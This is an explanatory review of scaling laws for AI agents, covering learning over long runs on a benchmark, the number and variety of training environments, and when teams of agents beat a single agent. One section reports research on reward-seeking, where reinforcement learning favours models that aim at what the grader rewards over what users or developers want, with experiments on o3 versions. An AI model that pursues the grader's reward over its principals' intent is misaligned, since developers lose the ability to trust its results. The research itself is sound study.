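An R² close to 1 is easy to reach with this kind of data. A best-so-far score cannot fall, and averaging about 400 curves smooths out their jumps, so almost any formula that rises and levels off will fit closely. Even a straight line against the logarithm of time, which has no ceiling, has an R² between 0.97 and 0.999 on the six averages published for each model.

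Other S-curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid. Pooled over the 12-, 28- and 72-hour runs, the log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, and three other S-curves with the same number of parameters had errors of 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404. The straight line, with one parameter fewer, had an error of 0.717. Its larger error is reasonable evidence that the curves level off, but the S-curves' errors differ by only about a hundredth of a point on a 100-point scale, which is too little to show which S-curve is right.

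Zhu and colleagues accept this and prefer the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons. They point out that the score rises fastest against the logarithm of time at 50% of the ceiling for the log-sigmoid, 37% for the Gompertz curve, and about 63% for the Weibull curve. Opus passes all three levels between about 30 and 80 minutes into a run, so frequent scoring in the first hour and a half might distinguish the curves better than running agents for several more days.

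The height of the ceiling can be very uncertain. GLM-5.1's six published averages, which run from 26.0 at 2 hours to 37.4 at 12 hours, fit log-sigmoids with ceilings of 50 and 100 about equally well, both with an R² above 0.995. The curve with the lower ceiling predicts a score of about 45 after 72 hours and about 48 after 30 days, while the other predicts about 50 and 67. Scores from the first two hours would narrow the range. Opus's averages bend more, so they constrain the ceiling better, but Zhu and colleagues caution that even a well-fitted S_max is only the score attainable over the period studied. Longer runs might reach parts of a task that shorter runs could not.

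Scores on single tasks don't follow the smooth average curve. Some climb steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. In one run on the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its largest jump came between hours 4 and 5, when it calibrated a physical model of the two merging black holes and its score rose from 52.3 to 59.7.

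The timing also varies greatly between tasks. When the task was to write an AI player for the strategy game Battle for Wesnoth, Opus averaged 84.0 after 2 hours and 88.0 after 12. When it was to locate a source of groundwater contamination, Opus averaged 7.5 after 2 hours, 28.5 after 8 and 48.4 after 12, with no sign of levelling off. The fit became steadily more accurate as the researchers averaged more tasks, from one to all 134. The law describes a population of tasks, so it is little help in deciding whether to give an agent another six hours on one of them.

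### Why solving one part might unlock the next

To explain the curve, Zhu and colleagues treat a task as a network of small score units, such as tests to pass or lemmas to prove. Each unit is either locked or unlocked. Their derivation has five steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has unlocked, so x = S/S_max. This assumes that the set of attainable units stays the same during the run. Unlocked units also stay unlocked, which suits a best-so-far score.
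2. Unlocked units make some of the locked ones easier to reach, as a program that runs makes it possible to find its bugs. The assumption is that a locked unit opens at a rate proportional to the total help it gets from unlocked ones. New score therefore appears only at the frontier between the two groups.
3. If help is spread evenly enough across the network, the total help crossing the frontier is proportional to x(1 − x). Growth is slow at first because little is unlocked, and slow at the end because little is left. The same equation describes an infection spreading through a population that mixes freely. This step assumes that the task has no serious bottlenecks or long chains of prerequisites.
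4. Suppose that each further step in difficulty multiplies the necessary searching by the same factor, say ten, and that the agent searches at a steady rate. Ten hours then take it one step further than one hour, and 100 hours two steps further. The difficulty it reaches grows with the logarithm of time, which gives dx/d(ln t) = β·x(1 − x). The solution of this equation is the log-sigmoid. The assumption is that the network has the same structure at every level of difficulty.
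5. Averaging over many tasks removes the jumps of single tasks. For the average to follow the same curve, the tasks must have nearly the same midpoint and steepness.

The researchers prove that the average approaches a log-sigmoid under these conditions, but some of their own tasks seem to violate them. In a task based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agent earns no credit for the main results until it has proved all the results they depend on. Step 3 rules out this kind of prerequisite chain.

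Step 5 is even harder to accept. Opus reached half of its 12-hour score in under 2 hours on the Wesnoth task, but only after more than 4 hours on the groundwater task. Such differences can change the fitted β even when the curve fits the average well. Suppose half of the tasks had a midpoint of 15 minutes and the other half a midpoint of 4 hours, all with a β of 1. Between 2 and 12 hours, a single log-sigmoid would still fit their average with an R² of about 0.996, but with a β of about 0.78. The fitted β would then partly measure how much the tasks differ, as well as how quickly the agent progresses on each.

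A simpler explanation might be that the units in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty and each is unlocked once the agent has spent enough time on it. The average score would then trace an S-curve even if no unit helped to unlock another. If the times needed follow a log-normal distribution, the score follows the log-probit curve, the rival with an error of 0.398. Zhu and colleagues reject this explanation because they think progress depends on earlier progress. They present their own theory as one sufficient mechanism and list bottlenecks and scattered midpoints among the reasons it could fail.

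### Continuous work and fresh starts

A best-so-far score would also rise if an agent kept trying without learning anything. To test for this, Zhu and colleagues had Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways: one continuous run in which it kept its files and feedback, and six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, with only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

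This rules out luck as the whole explanation for the rising curves, at least for Opus on these tasks. It also agrees with the earlier calculation that repeating a whole task is an inefficient way to cope with length. But it does not show that the continuous agent had come to understand the problem better, because an agent that starts again every two hours must also redo its work. A programmer who lost all their files every two hours would probably fall behind too, even if they remembered everything they had tried.

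In another experiment, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on 14 tasks in a Ralph loop, which starts a new conversation at least every two hours but lets the agent keep its files, a page of progress notes and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 in the loop and 42.6 in ordinary runs, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Losing the conversation did not lower either model's average score when the files and notes were kept. Much of the 6.9-point advantage of continuous work may therefore come from what the agent has written down or built rather than from the conversation itself, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

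How much of the conversation the agent can take in at once seems to matter somewhat. Zhu and colleagues ran Opus on 42 tasks with context limits of 200,000 and one million tokens. The larger limit raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. The gap narrowed slightly over time, whereas one would expect it to widen if the larger limit mainly helped the agent remember a long run.

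### Learning speed across model generations

The paper's other main claim is that newer models learn faster. Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which models from September 2025 onwards had similar first-attempt scores, averaging about 7 points. They defined learning speed as the number of points a model gains in the first two hours. This gain rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

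A line fitted to the top two models at each release date gives a doubling time of about three months. The two endpoints alone give 74 days, and a three-month doubling time would produce only about a fivefold rise over the same period. This mismatch shows that the estimate is rough, which is expected with 18 tasks and less than a year of releases. The estimate is close to the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's time horizons, but the two trends measure different things.

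In the ByteDance study, learning speed doubled every three months between successive models, each tested for two hours. No agent became a faster learner through longer interaction. Chen (2026), in *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, mistakenly reported that agents can double their learning speed every three months by interacting with real environments for long periods.

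"Learning speed" is also a questionable name for the measure. On the full benchmark, four of the five models had reached 75% or 76% of their 12-hour score after two hours, and GLM-5.1 had reached 70%. Opus scored far higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at both times, but after two hours both had reached the same share of their 12-hour score. If the 18 tasks show the same pattern, a larger two-hour gain mostly means that the model can reach a higher score.

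Choosing tasks with similar first scores removes some of the effect of prior knowledge, but probably not all of it, because two models can start with equally poor solutions while one knows far more about how to fix them. A faster model can also do more in two hours, but Zhu and colleagues found no consistent rise in the number of submissions. Later models improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, which suggests that they used each attempt better.

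The trend cannot last long on a 100-point scale. A model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93, so once a model gains 30 points in two hours, the gain can double fewer than two more times. Tracking a longer trend would require harder tasks or a measure without a ceiling.

No independent replication of either the curve or the trend seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One would be feasible because ByteDance has released 51 of the tasks and the scoring software. Repeating the main experiment on those tasks would take about 1,800 hours of running time per model. However, the released tasks don't represent the full set. According to the project page, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), they include 14 of the 19 optimisation tasks but only 4 of the 39 scientific ones. Opus averages 44.2 on them after 12 hours, compared with 51.3 on the full set, so a replication could find different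 constants even if the law holds.

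## The number and variety of training environments

EdgeBench measured what an agent gains from more hours in one environment during a single run. An agent can also gain experience earlier, during training, when a developer can add new environments as well as more hours. Performance in unseen environments tends to rise with the number of training environments. It is less clear whether this increase follows a scaling law, and the detailed figures from simple video games do not fit a power law.

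### Generated levels in CoinRun

Researchers used to train and test game-playing agents on the same games, so a high score could come from memorising them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) distinguished memorisation from generalisation using CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a random number. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. Because the supply of levels is almost endless, the researchers could train an agent on a fixed set and test it on levels it had not seen.

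Agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unbounded supply from which each saw about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so those with larger sets saw more variety and repeated levels less often. The table shows the share of levels completed by two kinds of network, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deep network, training levels | Deep network, new levels |
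|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 8,000 | 84.0% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unbounded | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. The deep network improved much faster as the number of training levels grew. With 500 levels, it did as well on new levels as the shallow network would with roughly 5,000, so the number of levels needed depends heavily on the agent. Making the agent's actions more random during training also narrowed the gap in performance between training levels and new ones.

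### What each doubling adds

If failures on new levels followed a power law in the number of training levels, each doubling of that number would cut failures by the same percentage. For the deep network in CoinRun, successive doublings from 500 levels cut failures by 23%, 40%, 55%, 34% and 18%. Cobbe and colleagues also published results over a wider range for a maze game in which the agent sees only the cells around it.

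| Training mazes | Failures on new mazes | Cut from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.9% | |
| 2,000 | 25.9% | 19% |
| 4,000 | 22.2% | 14% |
| 8,000 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 16,000 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 32,000 | 6.9% | 45% |
| 64,000 | 2.3% | 67% |
| 128,000 | 0.9% | 61% |
| 256,000 | 0.8% | 12% |

A power law drawn through the results for 1,000 and 8,000 mazes predicts a 7% failure rate at 128,000 mazes, almost eight times the real figure. Between 8,000 and 64,000 mazes, the failure rate falls almost exponentially, by about 44% for every 16,000 mazes added. This pattern is based on four points chosen after the results were known, so it describes the data but doesn't establish a law. The curve flattens at the end because even an agent trained on unlimited mazes fails 0.6% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

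One possible reason for the accelerating improvement is that, with training time fixed, each maze comes up less often as more are added. Memorising individual mazes then helps less, and learning a general way of navigating eventually helps more. Scores on the training mazes also rose, from 92% with 1,000 mazes to 99% with 16,000, which fits this idea. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar rise in a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, and they attribute it to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum.

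In that harder version, the gap between scores on old and new levels was also a poor guide to when variety stops helping. With 6,400 training levels, the gap had almost closed: the scores were 11.7 points on old levels and 11.4 on new ones. With 409,600 training levels, the score on new levels was 15.2, a third higher.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to the 16 games of the Procgen collection, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents overfitted to small sets, doing much better on the training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

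In another experiment, the Procgen agents always played the same sequence of levels and had to complete each one before moving to the next. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Each Procgen agent trained on only one game, so the experiments measure how well an agent plays new levels of that game. They don't test whether training on fifteen games helps an agent play a sixteenth.

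### XLand's changing tasks

DeepMind's XLand was an attempt at much broader variety. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, build each XLand task from three parts:

- a world, which consists of the terrain and the starting positions of the objects and players
- a game, which gives every player a goal
- the other players, whose behaviour can vary

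The goals combine simple conditions, such as being near, on, holding or seeing something. A player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else stand near the yellow sphere while watching an opponent. In hide and seek, one player has to see the other, who has to stay out of sight. A match lasts 900 time steps, about two minutes, and a player earns one point for every step in which its goal is met.

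One of the agents played 700,000 different games in training. The agents became capable when the training process kept generating new tasks to suit their current ability and each generation learned from the last. Drawing games from a fixed distribution did not produce a capable agent. The final agent earned some reward on every test level that people could solve, including versions of capture the flag, a game it had never trained on.

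The criterion of earning "some reward" is easy to meet, because a single step in the right state earns a point. Stooke and colleagues also tracked percentiles of a normalised score, because the maximum reward differs so much between tasks. The comparison with a fixed distribution is good evidence that the choice of tasks matters, but it doesn't show how performance grows with the number of games, because it didn't vary that number.

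### New places for robots

A clearer claim of a scaling law comes from robotics. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained robots on human demonstrations and varied the number of environments and objects in the data. Performance in unseen environments and with unseen objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Adding demonstrations in the same environment soon produced little further improvement.

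The benefit of adding environments under such a law depends on the exponent. If failures fall as n^(−b), where n is the number of environments, doubling n cuts them by 29% when b is 0.5 and by 16% when b is 0.25. Halving the failures takes 4 times as many environments in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. Doubling the number of demonstrations in environments where the robot has already trained takes about as much recording time as doubling n but, past a certain point, reduces failures by almost nothing.

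This is compatible with the finding by Xu and colleagues that a simulated robot arm kept improving as they added demonstrations of one task. They tested the arm on that same task, where more examples help directly. Lin's robots had to work in new places, and a thousand recordings from one kitchen contain little information about other kitchens.

### More tasks or more environments

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper from May 2026, distinguishes tasks from environments, which helps to sort counts of things as different as levels, games and kitchens. An environment is new only if it changes the available actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes or what feedback it gets. Changing only the goal, constraints, starting situation or test of success makes a new task. The paper classifies a training method by whether it mainly produces attempts, tasks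 or environments.

By these definitions, CoinRun's levels are tasks, because they change the starting situation but not the rules. Most of XLand's variations are also tasks, because players always have the same controls and the same kind of observations, and objects obey the same physics. Changing the other players is an exception, since a new opponent changes how the world responds to the agent's actions.

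The older experiments therefore tested agents on new tasks under familiar rules, and a curve fitted to their results may not hold when the rules change. For example, an agent that can finish any CoinRun level may fail if a different button makes it jump or if touching the coin kills it.

With software agents, it is just as easy to mistake new tasks for new environments. A generator might produce thousands of web pages but check only the links that its own tasks use. The position paper counts that as adding tasks. A new environment has to be a working system that an agent can explore repeatedly, and its rules or controls have to differ from those of the other environments.

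### Evidence from language-model agents

For agents built on language models, the best evidence of a scaling law is still *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, in which environments had the largest exponent in every combination tested. That consistency is unlikely to be luck. It is stronger evidence for ranking environments above tasks and recorded attempts than for any particular exponent, which could change outside the range of the fit.

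Other work shows an upward trend but gives no formula for it. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews two projects, AgentGym and AgentBank, that trained agents on a mixture of web browsing, tool use, programming and simulated physical tasks. The mixture improved results both in the domains the agents had trained on and in others. This is a much weaker result than a curve, because it can't be used to predict how much the next ten environments will add.

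Huang and colleagues also warn of diminishing returns from simply adding more dissimilar environments. In one study they review, no single learning method worked in every environment as the collection became more diverse, although the best result achievable by any method kept rising. If so, a developer who uses one training method throughout may see performance level off for reasons that have little to do with the environments.

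Some developers already treat it as settled that the diversity of environments matters more than the volume of data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim and also states that shallow environments add little, however many attempts they yield. The Microsoft team trained web-browsing agents on live websites and on six synthetic ones, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. A coding agent built each synthetic site from recordings of people using the original, usually over three to five rounds of human review.

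The 9-billion-parameter agent completed 63.4% of the tasks in a benchmark covering 136 popular websites, compared with 34.1% for the team's previous model. Very little of this gain can be confidently credited to diversity, because Awadallah and colleagues also changed the underlying model, the system that produced the demonstrations and the checks that filtered them. They held out some tasks on the synthetic sites for testing, but those tasks take place on the same six sites used in training, so they don't test the agent on new environments.

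### A thousand near-copies

Suppose a generator makes each environment by picking one of 100 designs at random and changing only the names and colours. On average, 100 environments would include about 63 of the designs, 200 would include about 87, and 1,000 would include practically all of them. Performance plotted against the number of environments would therefore level off even if it followed a perfect power law in the number of distinct designs. This could explain some reports of diminishing returns.

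*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* proposes a way to tell copies apart. Take two environments, E and E′, and let a set of test agents act in each for H steps. Each run leaves a record z of what the agent observed, what it did and what feedback it got. The behavioural distance between the environments is

d(E, E′) = the largest value, over all test agents π, of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

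P is the probability of each possible record, and D is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the distance is zero, none of the test agents could tell the environments apart, even if their code is completely different. Two web shops that run on different databases but look and respond identically would count as one environment.

This works well for exact copies but badly for near-copies. If two shops differ only in background colour, every record from one differs from every record from the other. If D is the total variation distance, a common choice, the shops are as far apart as two environments can be, even though the same skills work in both. This measure also misses differences that appear only after more than H steps, or only after an action that no test agent tries.

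Stooke and colleagues compare XLand's games using their own distance measure and plot them on a map, with similar games close together. Another approach would be to measure transfer by training an agent in one environment and testing how much better it does in another. Differences in background colour would then hardly matter for a good learner. But measuring transfer would take a lot of computation, since a thousand environments make about half a million pairs, and the result would depend on the learner, as the two CoinRun networks showed.

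No overall measure of variety shows whether the environments vary in the respect that matters. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward on every level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that trained on such levels and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A few levels with the coin somewhere else might have corrected this, but more levels of the same kind would not have.

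### What varied training selects for

Variety may also affect the kind of agent that training produces. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that.

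An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, sets out the reasoning in a toy model.

1. Some of a model's attempts involve reward-seeking and the rest do not. Let z be the share that do, and let s₁ and s₂ be the success rates with and without it. In the standard equation for competing strategies, z changes at the rate z(1 − z)(s₁ − s₂), so the more successful approach spreads.
2. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach the same success rate. Once they do, neither has an advantage and z stops changing. The outcome depends on which approach gets ahead early and how fast the other catches up.
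3. Practice in one environment carries over to others. A trick that suits one environment carries over poorly. Asking what the grader wants may carry over well, because every training environment has some kind of grader.
4. Adding environments therefore speeds up the approach that carries over better.

A simple calculation shows why fixed compute matters. Suppose a model splits one unit of practice equally among n environments, and a tenth of what it learns about a general strategy in one environment carries over to each of the others, while local tricks do not carry over. With 10 environments, a local trick gets 0.1 units of practice in each and the general strategy gets the equivalent of 0.19. With 100 environments, the figures are 0.01 and about 0.11. The general strategy's advantage grows from a factor of about two to about eleven, mostly because practice on each local trick falls tenfold.

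In the toy model, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win follows a scaling law. The number rises as the model's initial probability of trying reward-seeking falls, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. In simulations where the environments varied in similarity, three ways of arranging them gave similar slopes.

This depends on some strong assumptions. Reward-seeking has to help on average and generalize at least as well as the alternatives. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does nothing to help attempts that involve reward-seeking, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that the extra reasoning is a disadvantage. If a reward-seeker still needs the local skill to do the task, training might work better by improving that skill alone.

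Another comment points out that arithmetic also generalises well, though it isn't reward-seeking. The argument applies to any broadly useful skill, including the ones developers want, and the maze agents' success on new mazes could be an example of the same process. A higher score on unseen environments can't show which general strategy a model has learned, because a reward-seeker should do well on them too.

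Van der Weij and colleagues report that their framework held up across several training pipelines and models. Evidence from large models concerns a related question, the amount of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the role of variety, because the later versions had received more training, not a wider range of environments at the same compute.

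The effect may not be general either. It did not appear in a replication on the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji, 2026). The two models differ in far more than their training environments, so we can't attribute the different results to the variety of environments. *Physics of RL* suggests testing this more directly by training small models on different numbers of environments and measuring how strong their initial tendency towards reward-seeking has to be before it takes over. If the prediction is right, a weaker initial tendency should be enough in models trained on more environments.

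## Task structure, tool count and teams of agents

Most of the complexity variables so far are counts of things like cities, moves, hours or environments. Two tasks with the same count can still differ in whether several workers can do parts of the task at once or each step depends on the last, and in how many tools they need (two or sixteen, for example). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such properties predict when a team of AI agents does better than a single agent.

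### Five ways to organise the work

The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents. They used nine language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
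| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and a final step joins their outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate as equals until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

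The success rates match the results on the first four benchmarks, and the researchers later added two more. On average, the best kind of team was only about one percentage point better than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. But single agents had almost the same success rate as centralised teams and about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, so the comparison seems to have favoured the teams.

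### One parallel task and one sequential task

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The gains and losses below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 16 | 63% | +6% | −11% |
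| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 7 | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 4 | 57% | −39% | −70% |

A typical Finance-Agent question is about a merger. A single agent searches the news, the company's filings and other sources one after another, and covers too few of them. A centralised team can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, because no agent needs another's findings to start. The coordinator then combines the results.

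One task in PlanCraft is to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and made the wall, all in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up the budget.

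*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such losses. It compares an agent that sees the full context with one that sees only a message written from that context. The message can't contain more information about the correct answer than the context does, so an ideal single agent does at least as well as a team that relies on such messages. Real agents use long contexts imperfectly, so a team could still do better.

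These examples don't establish that decomposability, the extent to which a task splits into parallel parts, is the complexity variable, because Kim and colleagues never measured it on its own. They gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 that combines how strictly its steps depend on each other, how much its environment changes, and how badly teams did on it. Including team performance makes the score partly circular as a predictor of whether teams help. Even so, the score is almost the same for Finance-Agent (0.407), where teams gained most, and PlanCraft (0.419), where they lost most. Kim and colleagues also propose that teams help below a score of about 0.40 and hurt above it. Finance-Agent is on the wrong side of that threshold, and so is SWE-bench Verified, where teams hurt performance despite a score of 0.255.

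### How errors spread

The widely repeated figure that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold comes from the table's last column. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for Google's research blog, describes it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. In the full paper, however, it is an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, derived from the tokens in the agents' records.

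The effect on final results is much smaller. The average failure rate is 1.18 times the single agent's for independent teams, 1.03 for hybrid, 1.01 for centralised and 0.98 for decentralised ones.

The ranking still makes sense, because independent agents never see each other's work and the final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, whereas the Tower of Hanoi system voted on every move. A coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the answer. It helped most with forgotten facts, which occurred at a rate of 16% to 25% for single agents and 8% in centralised teams. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

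### The fitted equation

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression with 20 parameters to all 260 results. With only some of the terms written out, it is

success = 0.430 + 0.126·I + 0.166·T + 0.040·n + 0.250·B − 0.236·B·n − 0.096·E·T + 13 other terms

I is the model's score on a general intelligence index, T is the number of tools, n is the number of agents, B is the single agent's success rate on the same benchmark, and E is the arrangement's efficiency, or success divided by the relative number of turns. Some terms use logarithms, and the predictors are measured in standard deviations from their means. No term represents decomposability.

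In cross-validation, the equation explained 37% of the variation in success. It also identified the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the combinations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for a random choice. These combinations came from the same benchmarks as the rest of the data, although Kim and Liu describe them as unseen tasks. Choosing the arrangement that usually won on each benchmark might work nearly as well. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted its success rates poorly.

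The tool terms are particularly hard to trust. Kim and colleagues interpret the negative coefficient of E·T as a sign that coordination overhead is greater when a task needs many tools. But single agents have the highest efficiency, at 0.466 compared with 0.074 to 0.234 for teams, so when a task has many tools, this term lowers the prediction most for single agents. The raw results show no clear tool penalty for teams either. Teams roughly matched a single agent when there were 16 tools and did far worse when there were four. Each benchmark has its own number of tools, so the study has only six data points on tool count. Once the researchers allowed for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.205).

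The coefficients also changed when the researchers added two benchmarks to the original four. The share of variation explained fell from 51% to 37%, and the E·T coefficient shrank from −0.330 to −0.096. A term for accelerating returns to intelligence, which had been significant, fell to zero. Such changes are normal for a regression on a few benchmarks, but the constants of a scaling law should not depend so heavily on which benchmarks are in the fit.

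### The 45% rule

The most useful result is a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. It comes from the two terms that contain the number of agents, n, but no other measure of the team. Adding agents changes predicted success in proportion to 0.040 − 0.236·B, where B is the single agent's standardized success rate. This is zero when B is 0.17 standard deviations above average. The confidence interval for the 0.040 is −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

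The threshold comes from the interaction −0.236·B·n, which is not significant in Kim and colleagues' strictest test (p = 0.105). They call this saturation effect their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score, 0.250·B, stays significant in that test, but that term means only that teams also do well where single agents do.

In a separate check, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Picking the best of four favours the teams, because each combination had only 20 tasks and one team is likely to score well by luck. If the four teams are averaged instead, the rule is right in 13 of 16. All seven combinations at or above 45% show losses, so the evidence that teams hurt strong agents is better than the evidence that they help weak ones.

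Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out a statistical trap in such comparisons. If a single agent happens to be lucky, its score is too high and the gain from using a team looks too small, and the opposite happens if it is unlucky. Gains therefore appear to shrink as baselines rise, even if the baseline has no real effect. With β for the true slope and λ for the share of variation in the baselines that is not luck, the measured slope is

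λ·β − (1 − λ)

In the 16 combinations, λ is about 0.8, so luck alone would produce a slope of about −0.2. The measured slope for the average team is −0.48, which implies a true slope of about −0.36. Luck therefore explains less than half of the pattern, and the rule probably reflects a real effect on these two benchmarks.

The advantage of teams when a single agent scores below 45% did not carry over to customer service. Yang and Shi compared single agents with centralised teams in about 7,950 simulated conversations about airline bookings, retail orders and phone problems. In their main analysis, teams scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the single agent was clearly below 45%, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The teams were handicapped because the coordinator could not see the exact definitions of the tools, and the agent that used the tools carried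 out only a quarter of the coordinator's orders to change records exactly as written. A better-designed team might have lost by less. Removing the token limit brought the teams level with single agents at best, at 5.5 times the usual cost.

### Newer models

Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using the web-research benchmark. All three models have the same intelligence score, so the equation gave the same prediction for each, that hybrid teams would do best and score 56%. Hybrid teams actually scored 39% to 44%, and another kind of team did better with every model.

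The 45% rule did better. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, and the best team improved on that by only 7% in relative terms. The two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone, and their relative gains were about 40%. Newer models can evidently still benefit from teams on tasks they find hard. Stronger models should need teams less on any given task, but they also make harder tasks worth attempting.

The researchers have described this in nearly opposite ways. Kim and Liu wrote in January 2026 that smarter models accelerate the need for teams. The journal version of the study is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), and it describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal scaling principle. That description is fair because neither this study nor Yang and Shi's included the strongest models of late 2026, so the threshold for those models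 is unknown.

### Larger teams

One formula in the study does look like a scaling law. The number of turns grows with the number of agents n as

turns = 2.72·(n + 0.5)^1.724

Kim and colleagues extrapolate the formula to 157 turns for ten agents, although their data cover teams of at most four. The formula also gives about 24 turns for any team of three, but independent teams averaged 11 and decentralised ones 26, so how the agents communicate matters at least as much as how many there are.

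The best team size varies between studies. In teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a single GPT-5-mini agent solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once in three runs, a medium-sized team solved 47 and a large team solved 39. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, but this does not measure how often they succeeded. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work with just one other agent.

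Costs may rise less steeply than the formula for turns suggests. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fitted power laws to the total output of agent teams on two benchmarks and got exponents of 0.54 and 0.72, so doubling the team raised total output by only 45% to 65%. The paper warns against extrapolating the fits because each benchmark had only three team sizes.

### Choosing from a library of skills

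A developer can often replace a team of agents with one agent and a library of skills, each with a short description and instructions for one kind of work. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) converted three small teams this way. Accuracy stayed about the same and token use fell by 54%. The single agent has to choose the right skill, however, which gets harder as the library grows.

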